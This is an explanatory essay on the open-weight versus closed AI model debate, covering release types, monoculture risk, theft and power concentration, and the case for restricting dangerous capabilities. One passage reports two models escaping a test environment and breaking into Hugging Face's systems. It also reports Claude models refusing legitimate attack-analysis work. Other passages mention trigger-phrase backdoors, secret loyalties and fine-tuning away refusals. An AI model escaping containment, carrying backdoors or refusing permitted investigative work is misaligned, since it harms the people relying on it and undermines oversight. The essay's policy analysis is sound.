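# Open-weight versus closed frontier AI models: who should hold dangerous capabilities

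## What open and closed mean, and how the dispute arose

An AI model is open-weight if anyone can download, run and modify its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A closed model's weights stay on its developer's servers, and everyone else uses the model through an app or a programming interface, which lets other software send it requests. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-6 are closed, while Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo are open-weight.

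For years the choice between open and closed models was mostly a matter of business and scientific custom. It became a dispute about safety as frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability of their time, acquired dangerous capabilities. These are abilities that could help someone cause severe harm, chiefly through cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some people think it reckless to make them available to anyone with an internet connection, and others think the same of leaving them with a few companies. Both sides often use the word "open" loosely, though much of the argument depends on exactly what a developer releases.

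### What a download contains

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of a word in a text. The software turns the text into numbers and combines them, through many layers of multiplication and addition, with other numbers called weights. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them over an enormous quantity of text to improve the predictions. Later rounds of training adapt the model to answer questions and carry out tasks. Training takes a great deal of money and computing power, and it produces a file of weights. The file for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, held 2.8 trillion of them.

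Programs for running such files are easy to find. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists seven that work with its model. Suitable hardware is harder to get. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights, of which it uses 42 billion at any one step, and Meta ran it on two Apple desktop computers with a combined terabyte of memory. Kimi K3 would not fit on those machines, since it takes up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte per weight. Many people who use an open-weight model therefore rent it from a hosting company, but they can choose among hosts or move to their own machines if they can afford them.

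Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without sending data to the developer, and can keep using the same version indefinitely. They can also examine the model's internal workings as it runs and change its behaviour, usually by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model at a small fraction of the original cost. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own records without letting them leave the building. Fine-tuning can also be used to stop a model from refusing to write malware. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that training a model for a harmless purpose can also weaken its protections by accident, and that standard tests can miss the damage.

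The customer of a closed model has none of these options except on the developer's terms. They send a request and get an answer.

### What the developer of a closed model keeps

Safeguards are the measures developers take against misuse. They train the model to refuse certain requests, and this safeguard is part of the weights. The others run on the developer's servers and include filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring for suspicious patterns of use, and account bans. Someone who downloads the weights gets the trained refusals but not the other safeguards.

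When Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 generally available in June 2026, its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, according to the company's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. A closed developer can also keep adjusting such safeguards after launch. If a filter turns out to be too loose or too strict, the developer can change it for every customer the same day.

The developer of a closed model can also withdraw it altogether, or a government can force the developer to do so. *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes how a US Commerce Department export-control order forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5 fully offline. James Landay, the institute's director, treats the episode as a warning to anyone who depends on a closed model. Someone worried about misuse could take it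 as proof that recalling a model works.

Developers cannot recall an open-weight model after release. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma note in *Untangling AI Openness* that once weights are public, the developer cannot patch the copies in circulation or enforce safeguards on them. Developers therefore have to take any measures against misuse before release. Moonshot cut hacking material from the data for Kimi K3.1 Pro before it released the weights, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training. A licence can forbid particular uses, but it is little more than a promise by the user. Meta's terms prohibited military use of its earlier Llama models by foreign forces, but Özcan and colleagues report that Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway.

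Kimi K3.1 Pro went from closed to open within two weeks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced the model on 23 October 2026, with access through the company's own apps and interface and a promise to release the weights by 4 November. For those twelve days it was in effect a closed model, and Moonshot could have filtered it, monitored its users or withdrawn it. The company then put the weights on Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI models, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported. Moonshot still has this control over its own service, but not over copies that others have downloaded.

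Developers can try to transfer some of a closed model's ability to another model through distillation, which means training the second model on the first one's outputs. Anyone who can collect enough answers through an interface can attempt this without access to the closed model's weights.

### From interface-only to open source

"Open-weight" and "open-source" mean different things, although companies and politicians often use them interchangeably. In software, open source means that anyone can read, change and redistribute a program's source code. The nearest equivalent in AI is a model published with enough of its weights, code and information about its training data for others to study, change and rebuild it. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, adopted a definition for AI along these lines in 2024. It requires developers to describe their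 training data in enough detail for others to assemble an equivalent dataset, but not to publish the data, some of which they may have no right to share.

Nobel and colleagues divide an AI system into eight components, from computing hardware to the people who build it, each of which can be more or less open. The weights, code and training data matter most in the choice between open and closed, and developers differ in how much of these they release.

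| What the developer releases | What outsiders can do | A current model |
|---|---|---|
| Access through an interface only | Send requests, within the developer's rules | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) |
| Weights, under a licence with conditions | Run and fine-tune the model, with limits on some uses | Muse Spark Open (Meta) |
| Weights, under a permissive licence | Run, fine-tune, sell and redistribute it | Gemma 4 (Google) |
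| Weights and much of the training data | Also study part of what it learned from | Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) |
| Weights, code, training data and methods | Also attempt to rebuild it from the beginning | Apertus 1.5 (Swiss AI Initiative) |

Some developers allow even less access than the top row describes. They offer a model only to users whose identity and purpose they have checked, which is called vetted access.

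The licence conditions in the second row are mostly commercial. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by a researcher who builds fully open models, describes $20 million thresholds above which companies selling access to Kimi K3 or Muse Spark Open need a separate agreement. The licence for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, requires a security review above $10 billion. Lambert adds that much of this has never been tested in court.

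Some models are fully open. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* site offers the model's training data, code, weights and methods, and *Olmo 3*, from the Seattle non-profit Ai2, lets researchers trace the model back to its training data. These models are much smaller than the leading open-weight models. Apertus comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

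Nearer the frontier, "open" almost always means open-weight only. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reviewed sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Özcan and colleagues mention protecting a competitive advantage and protecting privacy as legitimate reasons for withholding such information. A rival can do more with an account of how a model was made than with the finished model, and a large training set may well contain personal information. Customers also put little pressure on developers to disclose more. Amazon (2026) said it released Ergo because customers wanted to run a model on their own hardware or adapt it with their own data, and the weights are enough for either.

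Landay calls the result "open distribution". You can run the model, but you can't see what went into it or find out why it behaves as it does. This seriously limits scientific research and checks for bias. It makes almost no difference to misuse, because removing a model's refusals requires the weights but not the training data. The safety dispute is therefore mainly about weights, even when participants say "open source".

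### A short chronology

- **February 2019.** OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs, and published only a small version of it, citing the risk of misuse. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November.
- **February 2023.** Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and copies soon spread well beyond that group. In July it let the general public download the successor, Llama 2.
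- **January 2025.** DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the weights of R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and sell it. R1 came close to the best American closed models at a much lower cost.
- **July 2025.** The Trump administration's AI Action Plan came out in support of open models, while equating "open source" with "open weight", as Nobel and colleagues observe. Two weeks later OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2.
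- **April 2026.** Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software, because of the model's skill at hacking. The research group Epoch AI described the arrangement in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).
- **July 2026.** Moonshot released Kimi K3, then the largest open-weight model. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than twenty other companies warned Washington in an open letter against "premature restrictions" on such models.
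- **November 2026.** Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. When the model first appeared, Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, remarked that no open-weight model, or one about to become so, had scored this highly against the frontier.

Companies have changed their positions on openness. OpenAI began in 2015 with a promise of openness but closed its main models after GPT-2. In early 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that it might have been "on the wrong side of history". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta published an essay in praise of open-source AI in July 2024, but a year later he wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it released. Meta then published Muse Spark Open in October 2026.

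### Who publishes and who withholds in December 2026

Anthropic leads the closed side, with OpenAI and Google close behind. On 3 December its Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368, the highest of any publicly available model, on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used the same index to rank open-weight models. Kimi K3.1 Pro came first with 337, a score that a closed model had reached about three months earlier. On a different index, from Epoch AI, the lag has averaged four months in 2026. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, was the highest-scoring American open-weight model, with 323. These rankings leave out any models that the laboratories have built but not released.

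Moonshot's main Chinese rivals in open models are DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. Outside China, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and the French firm Mistral also release open models. Among the most capable models, the divide is roughly between closed American models and open Chinese ones. But Google publishes its Gemma models while keeping Gemini closed, and OpenAI does much the same with gpt-oss and GPT-6. A company can also favour open release in general and still hesitate over its best model. Meta rates Muse Spark Open below Muse Wonder, which it released the same week, according to AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026).

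Open-weight models are also heavily used. Mozilla found that in August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, were open-weight, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. These figures exclude requests that customers send directly to Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and models that people run on their own machines.

People can use a model through an interface, but they need its weights to look inside it or alter it freely, and its training data as well to find out how it came to be as it is. Who gets each kind of access is largely a matter of price and convenience when the model can do little harm. The dispute is over who should be able to use, inspect and alter models with dangerous capabilities.

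## The case that concentration makes everyone more vulnerable

Supporters of open release argue that leaving dangerous capabilities with a few companies is itself a danger. The best-known recent statement of this view is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter dated 24 July 2026 that Microsoft hosts on its website. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, many of which stand to gain from open models. Google and OpenAI signed even though they keep their best models closed, but Anthropic is not among the signatories.

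The letter is mostly about the economy, but it also makes a security argument. The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they deny that closed models are safe by default, because these "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Relying on a handful of closed models creates single points of failure, meaning components whose loss or compromise disables everything that depends on them.

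The claim covers several dangers. A flaw in one model could affect all its users at once. Its owner or a government could cut off their access. Someone could steal the model. Outsiders might never find out what is wrong with it. The people who control it could use it against everyone else. Publishing the weights helps with some of these dangers much more than with others.

### Failing together

Security researchers once made the argument about shared flaws against Microsoft. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), published by a trade association whose members included Microsoft's competitors, warned that Windows had become a monoculture. *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010), by one of the report's co-authors, compared the problem to the Irish potato famine, in which the farmers' potatoes were genetically identical and the same rot killed them all.

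Popular software also attracts more attacks. Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology policy blog, described a "monoculture penalty" in which attackers prefer common products and a virus spreads faster when most of the machines it reaches run the same program. Attackers have reason to prefer common AI models too. If most banks' assistants run on one model, a prompt that tricks it into revealing customer data will probably work at most banks.

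Suppose ten payment companies each depend on an AI model, and any model has a 1% chance per year of a flaw that disables every company using it. The companies could all use the same model, or they could use ten models whose flaws are independent.

| In one year | One shared model | Ten independent models |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of companies disabled | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one is disabled | 1% | 9.6% |
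| Chance that all ten are disabled | 1% | 1 in 100 billion billion |

The companies suffer the same number of failures on average with either arrangement. With independent models, one company fails about every ten years, more often than with the shared model, but shops can switch to the other nine. If all ten fail at once, nobody can pay. If the damage grows with the square of the number of companies disabled, ten simultaneous failures do a hundred times as much damage as one, and the shared model causes about nine times as much expected damage as independent models.

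This result depends heavily on the models' risks being independent. If a tenth of each model's risk came from a weakness that all ten shared, the chance of losing every company would be about 0.1%. That is ten times lower than with one model, but far higher than one in 100 billion billion.

AI models seem to make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, where 1 means the errors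 rise and fall exactly together.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much independent judgement a group of models provides. *N* forecasters whose errors have correlation *ρ* are worth *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. Ten copies of a small Llama model had a correlation of 0.70, so they were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Between different model families the correlation fell to 0.40, but ten forecasters were still worth only about 2.2 independent ones. The families were all open-weight and came from American, Chinese and French developers.

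These studies measured wrong answers, not outages. Outages are probably much more independent across companies, since a power cut at one company's data centre doesn't affect another's. The results are more worrying for shared blind spots, such as a type of malicious code that every model overlooks.

A monoculture can do harm even when no system fails. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, imagined two firms that take turns, in random order, hiring one person each from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that ranks them more accurately. If both use the algorithm, the second firm to hire has to take the next name on the same list, mistakes included, whereas its own ranking would give it an independent assessment of the remaining candidates. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly mild conditions,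 there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

The size of such losses is less clear. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. Individual applicants may still suffer. Kim and colleagues simulated twenty firms that each picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen interviewees at random. Some of them were presumably weak candidates any recruiter would have rejected. Kleinberg and Raghavan's result also depends on the firms competing for the same people, so it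 would not carry over to ten hospitals that use one model to check their software.

Schneier himself came to think that the monoculture argument had three flaws. Computers with the same operating system still differ in their networks, settings and protection, which is one reason the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Diversity is also expensive, and one system locked down by experts is safer than two managed by less skilled people. And with only two or three suppliers, you get little more diversity than with one. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) went further and defended monocultures, provided that software automatically introduces differences between the copies.

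Open-weight models do fairly well on the first of Schneier's points, because people alter them. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) counted more than 38,000 shared derivatives of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. Customers of a closed model mostly use the same weights from the same developer. But a derivative keeps most of what the original model learned. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes earlier research suggesting that systems built on the same model, or trained on the same data, tend to fail the same people. A weakness in Qwen could well appear in thousands of its derivatives, and Alibaba could not patch them.

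Many users of one popular open model are a monoculture too, because they share its flaws. If shared flaws were the only concern, spreading users across several unrelated closed models would be safer than having everyone download the same open one.

### Cutting users off

Users can lose access to a closed model through a deliberate decision as well as through a flaw. The owner can ban a customer, raise the price or retire the version a business depends on. A government can also order the owner to shut the model down, as the US government did with two Anthropic models in June 2026.

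In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan cites an estimate that three providers handle roughly 88% of the requests that American businesses send to language models in regular use. Kostanyan works for Reflection, which develops open-weight models, but the estimate comes from Menlo Ventures, an investor in the closed-model developer Anthropic. A business can protect itself against one provider's flaw or price rise by signing up with two of the three, but if all its providers are American, one order from the US government could stop them all.

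Open weights are a strong answer to this. Nobody can switch off a copy on your own machine, and it keeps working when a cloud service or an internet connection fails, as Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) points out. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer advises even companies that prefer a closed model to keep an open one ready.

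Krikorian also argues that the off switch does little for safety, because a laboratory can cut off only its own customers, and the people who worry Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "were never customers". This is overstated, since some criminals do use commercial models, and closed developers can watch for them and suspend their accounts, as AI Frontiers accepts. But Krikorian is right that a general shutdown mostly affects legitimate users, while anyone with a capable open model can carry on.

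The protection is weaker for people who rent an open-weight model from a hosting company, because a government can give orders to hosting companies too. Those customers may then have to find a host in another country or buy their own machines. A downloaded model also becomes outdated. A hospital that lost access to every new model would still have last year's, which is much better than nothing but may be a poor defence against attackers with newer ones.

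### A prize for thieves

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) is one of the fullest statements of the case against concentration. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, wrote it in reply to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for the most capable models. Many of the white paper's authors had connections to OpenAI and Google.

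Howard expected restrictions to create a strong motive for theft. If a model gave its holders a great advantage, everyone who cared about money or power would want the full version. A thief needs to copy the weights only once, and Howard thought that bribery, blackmail or trickery would often be enough. Ambitious people might also seek jobs at the laboratories, or at the government departments that supervised them. The developer and its least scrupulous rivals would then have the model, and the public would have nothing comparable to defend itself with.

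Publishing a model's weights removes the risk of theft, but it also gives the model to anyone who would have stolen it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone steals a closed model. Judged on misuse alone, publishing it makes sense only if a stolen model in a few hands would do more than ten times as much harm as a public one. Howard thinks a secret advantage could be that dangerous. If theft were almost certain, publishing would make sense even if a stolen model were only slightly more harmful than a public one. The case for publishing therefore depends a good deal on how well laboratories can protect their weights.

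Concern about theft can also be a reason to oppose openness. If five laboratories hold similar models, and each has a 2% chance per year of losing its weights, there is a 9.6% chance per year that at least one will lose them. Adding closed laboratories protects users against shared flaws but gives thieves more targets. Schneier quotes Mark Twain's advice to put all your eggs in one basket and guard the basket. Someone who feared theft above all, and did not want to publish weights, might reasonably prefer one very well protected laboratory to five.

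### Who gets to look inside

The developer of a closed model generally decides who may examine it, which version they see and for how long. Everyone else sees only the model's answers, and some faults rarely appear in them. For example, a model might write sound code unless a request contains a particular phrase, in which case it inserts a security hole. Testers who did not know the phrase could send a million requests without finding the fault.

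With the weights, outside researchers could look inside the model, retrain it to see whether hidden behaviours emerge, or run as many tests as their hardware allowed. They would not need permission, and the developer would not know what they were looking for. Other teams could repeat their tests on exactly the same model. AI Frontiers lists faults that such checks might find before a business relies on a model, including foreign propaganda, hidden backdoors in code and a tendency to send unauthorised emails to the police.

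Kostanyan complains that closed laboratories design their own tests, mark their own work and publish the results. Brookings adds that only people inside the companies examine how closed models work. Outside bodies such as the British government's AI Security Institute do test closed models, but they depend on the developers' cooperation, and few can examine the models' internals.

A developer could meet much of this complaint without publishing anything, by giving several independent teams full access and letting them report freely. The main objection is that the developer or a government would still choose the teams. A researcher whom both distrusted would get no access, and that researcher might be the one most inclined to look for faults. Open weights do give outsiders the chance to find a hidden fault, but no reliable method for finding it.

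### Power over everyone else

Howard worried mainly about what the legitimate owners might do. In 2023 the public could talk to GPT-4 through a chat window, while OpenAI had the model itself and could alter it, remove its restrictions or use it to help build the next one. Better models would help their owners make even better ones, and competitors would fall further behind. Howard thought the owners could eventually become more powerful than any state. If people got most of their information through one secret model, its owner could shape what they believed.

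Howard presented supporters of licensing with a dilemma. AI may turn out to be important but not overwhelming, in which case ordinary laws against harmful uses should be enough. Or it may become the most powerful technology in history, in which case restricting it to a few companies would give them power that nobody could take back. On this view, a stronger case that AI is dangerous is also a stronger reason not to leave it with a few companies. The argument's weak point is its assumption that wide access would keep power balanced. If a capability made attack much easier than defence, sharing it would give everyone the means to do harm but little protection.

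*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes the danger in more detail. People trying to seize power have always needed help from many others, such as soldiers and officials, whose refusal has stopped many attempts. AI systems could do the work of these helpers instead. A head of state could build military systems that obey only one person. Someone inside a laboratory could give a model a secret loyalty that later models inherit. A small group could also have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning or designing weapons.

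Publishing the weights would end exclusive access and give outsiders some chance of discovering a secret loyalty, but it would do little to stop a president who already commanded an army of obedient machines. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want rules on how AI may be used, audits for secret loyalties, and access to the strongest capabilities for several bodies that can check one another, such as different branches of government. Their work therefore supports the fear of concentration much more than it supports giving everyone the weights.

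### Weights without the hardware

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but some require specialised hardware that few people own, as Hedlin notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026). The models that require it include the largest ones, which usually have the most dangerous capabilities.

The amount of hardware also determines how much work a model can do. A company with 100,000 times as much computing power as a university can run about 100,000 times as many copies of the same model, and use them all to search for security holes while the university checks a few programs. The company is therefore far more powerful, even though both have the weights. This weakens the argument about power more than the arguments about cut-offs and scrutiny, since a hospital may need only one working copy, and a research team can learn a lot from one.

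Still, many more organisations can afford to run a frontier model than to train one. Universities, large companies and medium-sized governments could run Kimi K3.1 Pro, and smaller users can rent it. Any one organisation would find it harder to use a capability unopposed if several hundred independent organisations had it than if five did. This falls short of the equality Howard hoped for, but it would matter in a struggle for power.

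The leading open-weight models of 2026 come from a few companies with large computing budgets, most of them Chinese. They do not come from volunteers training models together on the graphics chips in their gaming computers, a possibility Howard raised in 2023. AI Frontiers concedes that only a few rich firms may be able to develop such models, and that these firms may share them only for a time. Moonshot or Alibaba, for example, could keep its next model closed.

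## The case for keeping dangerous capabilities closed

Few people want to stop developers from publishing models that translate menus or write ordinary software. The case for restriction concerns models that could help someone start a pandemic or shut down a power grid. Its supporters argue roughly as follows:

1. Some AI models have abilities that could help someone cause severe harm, or soon will.
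2. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can take them back.
3. Publication also removes every safeguard that depends on controlling access to the model.
4. A few malicious users are enough to cause the harm.
5. Past some level of danger, preventing the harm matters more than the benefits of publishing.

They conclude that developers should not publish the weights of models past that level.

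Only the last premise is a value judgement, and it still depends partly on facts, such as how large the benefits are. People who agreed on every fact could still disagree about whether a small chance of millions of deaths outweighs a large and nearly certain benefit, and about how much risk a company may impose on people who never accepted it.

Both sides largely agree that publication is irreversible and removes safeguards. The signatories of the July 2026 open letter conceded that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and Özcan and colleagues, who reject a simple choice between open and closed, accept this too. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic considers this loss of control a danger, while supporters of open release consider it an advantage. A model that nobody can withdraw appeals to a hospital that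 fears losing access, but also to a terrorist. The factual dispute is mostly about how much harm the models could do and whether anyone would use them to do it.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) gave an early academic version of the argument. It concluded that some future models would be too risky to publish, "at least initially", though publication might become safe once society had built better defences. It did not claim that any model of the time was too risky.

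Seger and colleagues also argued that developers can provide many of the benefits of openness in less risky ways, such as giving outside auditors private access. People can also benefit from a system they never use. If a drug-discovery model could also design poisons, a trusted laboratory could run it and everyone could still have the medicines. Seger and colleagues admitted that such alternatives have shortcomings, but to the extent that the alternatives work, restriction sacrifices fewer benefits than it first appears to.

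### Why a few people might be enough

Mass killing requires both motive and ability, and Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, that few people have both. Someone who could make and release a plague probably has a doctorate in biology, a promising career and a lot to lose, but someone who wants to kill strangers usually lacks the skill and discipline. There are exceptions, such as the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with sarin nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, though even it did not manage to attack with a contagious disease.

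Amodei fears that AI will let people without expertise do harm that now requires it. An average person with a motive could use a capable model as a kind of technical support for weeks or months to get past the steps at which amateurs now fail.

Suppose one person in a million would release a deadly virus if they could. Among 10,000 specialists with the necessary skills, there is about a 1% chance of finding even one such person. Among 100 million people with a model that supplies the skills, there would be about 100. If only one in a hundred of those had the patience to carry out the attack, there would still be about one attack.

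Nobody knows how many people would want to carry out a biological attack, and Amodei thinks the best objection is that there may be very few. Many violent people are impulsive, while a biological attack could take months of careful work. The attacker might also catch the disease and could not easily choose the victims. Amodei accepts that the world may be lucky in this way, but calls it "very flimsy protection". The hijackers of 11 September 2001 were patient, and a motive of this kind "only has to materialize once". He thinks an attack is unlikely to happen as soon as it becomes widely possible, but he sees a serious risk over several years.

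The cost of hardware is a weak safeguard against misuse, because running a model costs far less than training it. Seger and colleagues estimated that Meta's largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, but no more than six cents to run on a 750-word prompt. Spying on thousands of companies at once would still take a great deal of computing power, but finding one critical flaw in a power grid's software might not.

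The argument also depends on how well the victims can defend themselves. A biological virus spreads without help, whereas detection, vaccines and treatment require many people to organise quickly. Amodei is less worried about cyberattacks, because they are much less likely to kill people and defenders have at least some hope of keeping up. Someone could therefore consistently oppose publishing a model that is good at designing biological viruses and support publishing one that is equally good at hacking.

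### What Amodei proposed in July 2026

Anthropic's critics have accused it of wanting to ban open-weight models to protect its business. Amodei denied this on 27 July 2026, three days after the open letter (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026).

In the post on Anthropic's website, he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". They cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them, and businesses, developers and researchers find them valuable. He wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

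American officials were reportedly considering a narrower ban, which would stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Amodei thought this would address neither of the dangers that worry him most. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. This danger is the same whether or not the government publishes the weights. The most dangerous model might be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security services.

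Amodei's second concern is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models may have serious alignment problems, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. He thinks open-weight models may carry more of this risk than closed ones, wherever they come from. But a ban on business use would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

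He asked for three other measures instead:

- The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling. This is meant mainly to keep authoritarian governments behind, but it would also hamper the training of dangerous models outside the reach of American law.
- Governments should act against industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese companies build better models than their supply of chips would otherwise allow.
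- Developers should have to put all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, through safety tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

People disagree about whether such controls and tests could work. Amodei himself said that testing would have to be global to be effective, which would require China's agreement. He thought agreement might be possible, since China has no interest in biological terrorism either.

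The same test could affect open and closed models differently. If a closed model fails, its developer may be able to add a filter on its own servers and still release the model. Anthropic uses such a filter for biological weapons, and it accounts for close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models. The developer of an open-weight model would have to change the model itself or keep the weights private. Amodei pointed to new training methods that might make open-weight models safer, and said that testing should show whether open-weight models are riskier than closed ones.

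He agreed with the open letter that open weights widen access, strengthen some competition and give customers more control. But he rejected its claims that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, especially in biology.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this debate. In July 2026 it was preparing for a stock market listing that could value it at a trillion dollars, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). The law firm Mishcon de Reya found Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible, but warned that restricting access might favour large AI companies and would not stop sophisticated attackers.

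### Which mistake a developer can correct

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests both open and closed models and sells neither. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, AISI says that open release permanently removes the controls a closed developer has over its model. It therefore concludes that openly releasing models with dangerous capabilities creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

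A developer that regrets a release can stop offering the download, which slows the spread, and publish a safer replacement, as AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* suggests. But many users may not want the replacement. People usually have good reason to install a security update for ordinary software because it protects them, whereas a safety update for a model often removes something the model could do, as Seger and colleagues point out. Harmless and malicious users alike have a reason to keep the old version if they valued that ability.

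Suppose a developer doesn't know whether publishing a new model's weights would be dangerous. It can publish them now, or wait a year while experts test the model.

| | If the model is harmless | If the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Publish now** | People benefit at once | Severe harm may follow, and nobody can recall the model |
| **Wait a year** | People lose a year of benefits, then the developer publishes | The tests reveal the danger, and the developer keeps the weights private |

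A developer that withholds a harmless model can release it later, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019, but it cannot recall a dangerous model once its weights are public. Waiting therefore has value because it keeps both options open.

If there is a 1% chance that a model is dangerous, delaying the release of its weights makes sense only if releasing a dangerous model would do more than 99 times as much harm as delaying a harmless one. A pandemic that killed millions of people would probably meet this condition, but an increase in fraudulent emails probably would not.

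### What waiting costs

The table often overstates the value of waiting, partly because its figures are for tests that catch every dangerous model. If the tests caught only half, the harm would have to be nearly 200 times as great as the loss from delay to justify waiting.

The table also leaves out other developers. AISI found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed frontier in hacking. If another developer will publish an equally dangerous model in five months, withholding this one prevents at most five months of misuse. AISI still considers such a delay valuable because defenders with access to the best closed models can use the time to prepare. Defenders who lack that access, or don't use it, gain little from the delay.

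Researchers outside the company that develops a closed model cannot do work that requires its weights. AISI's Model Transparency team does some research of this kind. If the model already has millions of users, a fault that outside researchers might have found continues to affect those users.

Defenders may also lack the tools they need. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model repository. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with Anthropic's Claude models, but they refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an attack like launching one. The company then made progress with a version of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, as Brookings recounts. An exemption for trusted investigators might also have solved the problem, but Hugging Face needed a model that worked immediately.

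Customers also become more dependent on a model the longer it stays closed. The letter that Microsoft hosts raises the concern that they will become locked into one provider and lose the knowledge they have built up with its model. A business that has arranged its work around a closed model for three years will find it harder to leave than one that has used it for three months. The developer earns money from being the only supplier, so when the year is over, it has a financial reason to decide that the model is still too dangerous to publish.

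Releasing a model late does not fully correct the mistake of withholding it, because it cannot undo the research lost in the meantime or the attacks that better defences would have stopped. If Howard is right that exclusive control of AI could make a company more powerful than any state, the company might never have to release anything, and withholding would then be irreversible too. The case for waiting is strongest when the possible harm is sudden and enormous, when tests have a good chance of detecting it, and when someone other than the developer decides how long the wait should last.

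### The vulnerable world

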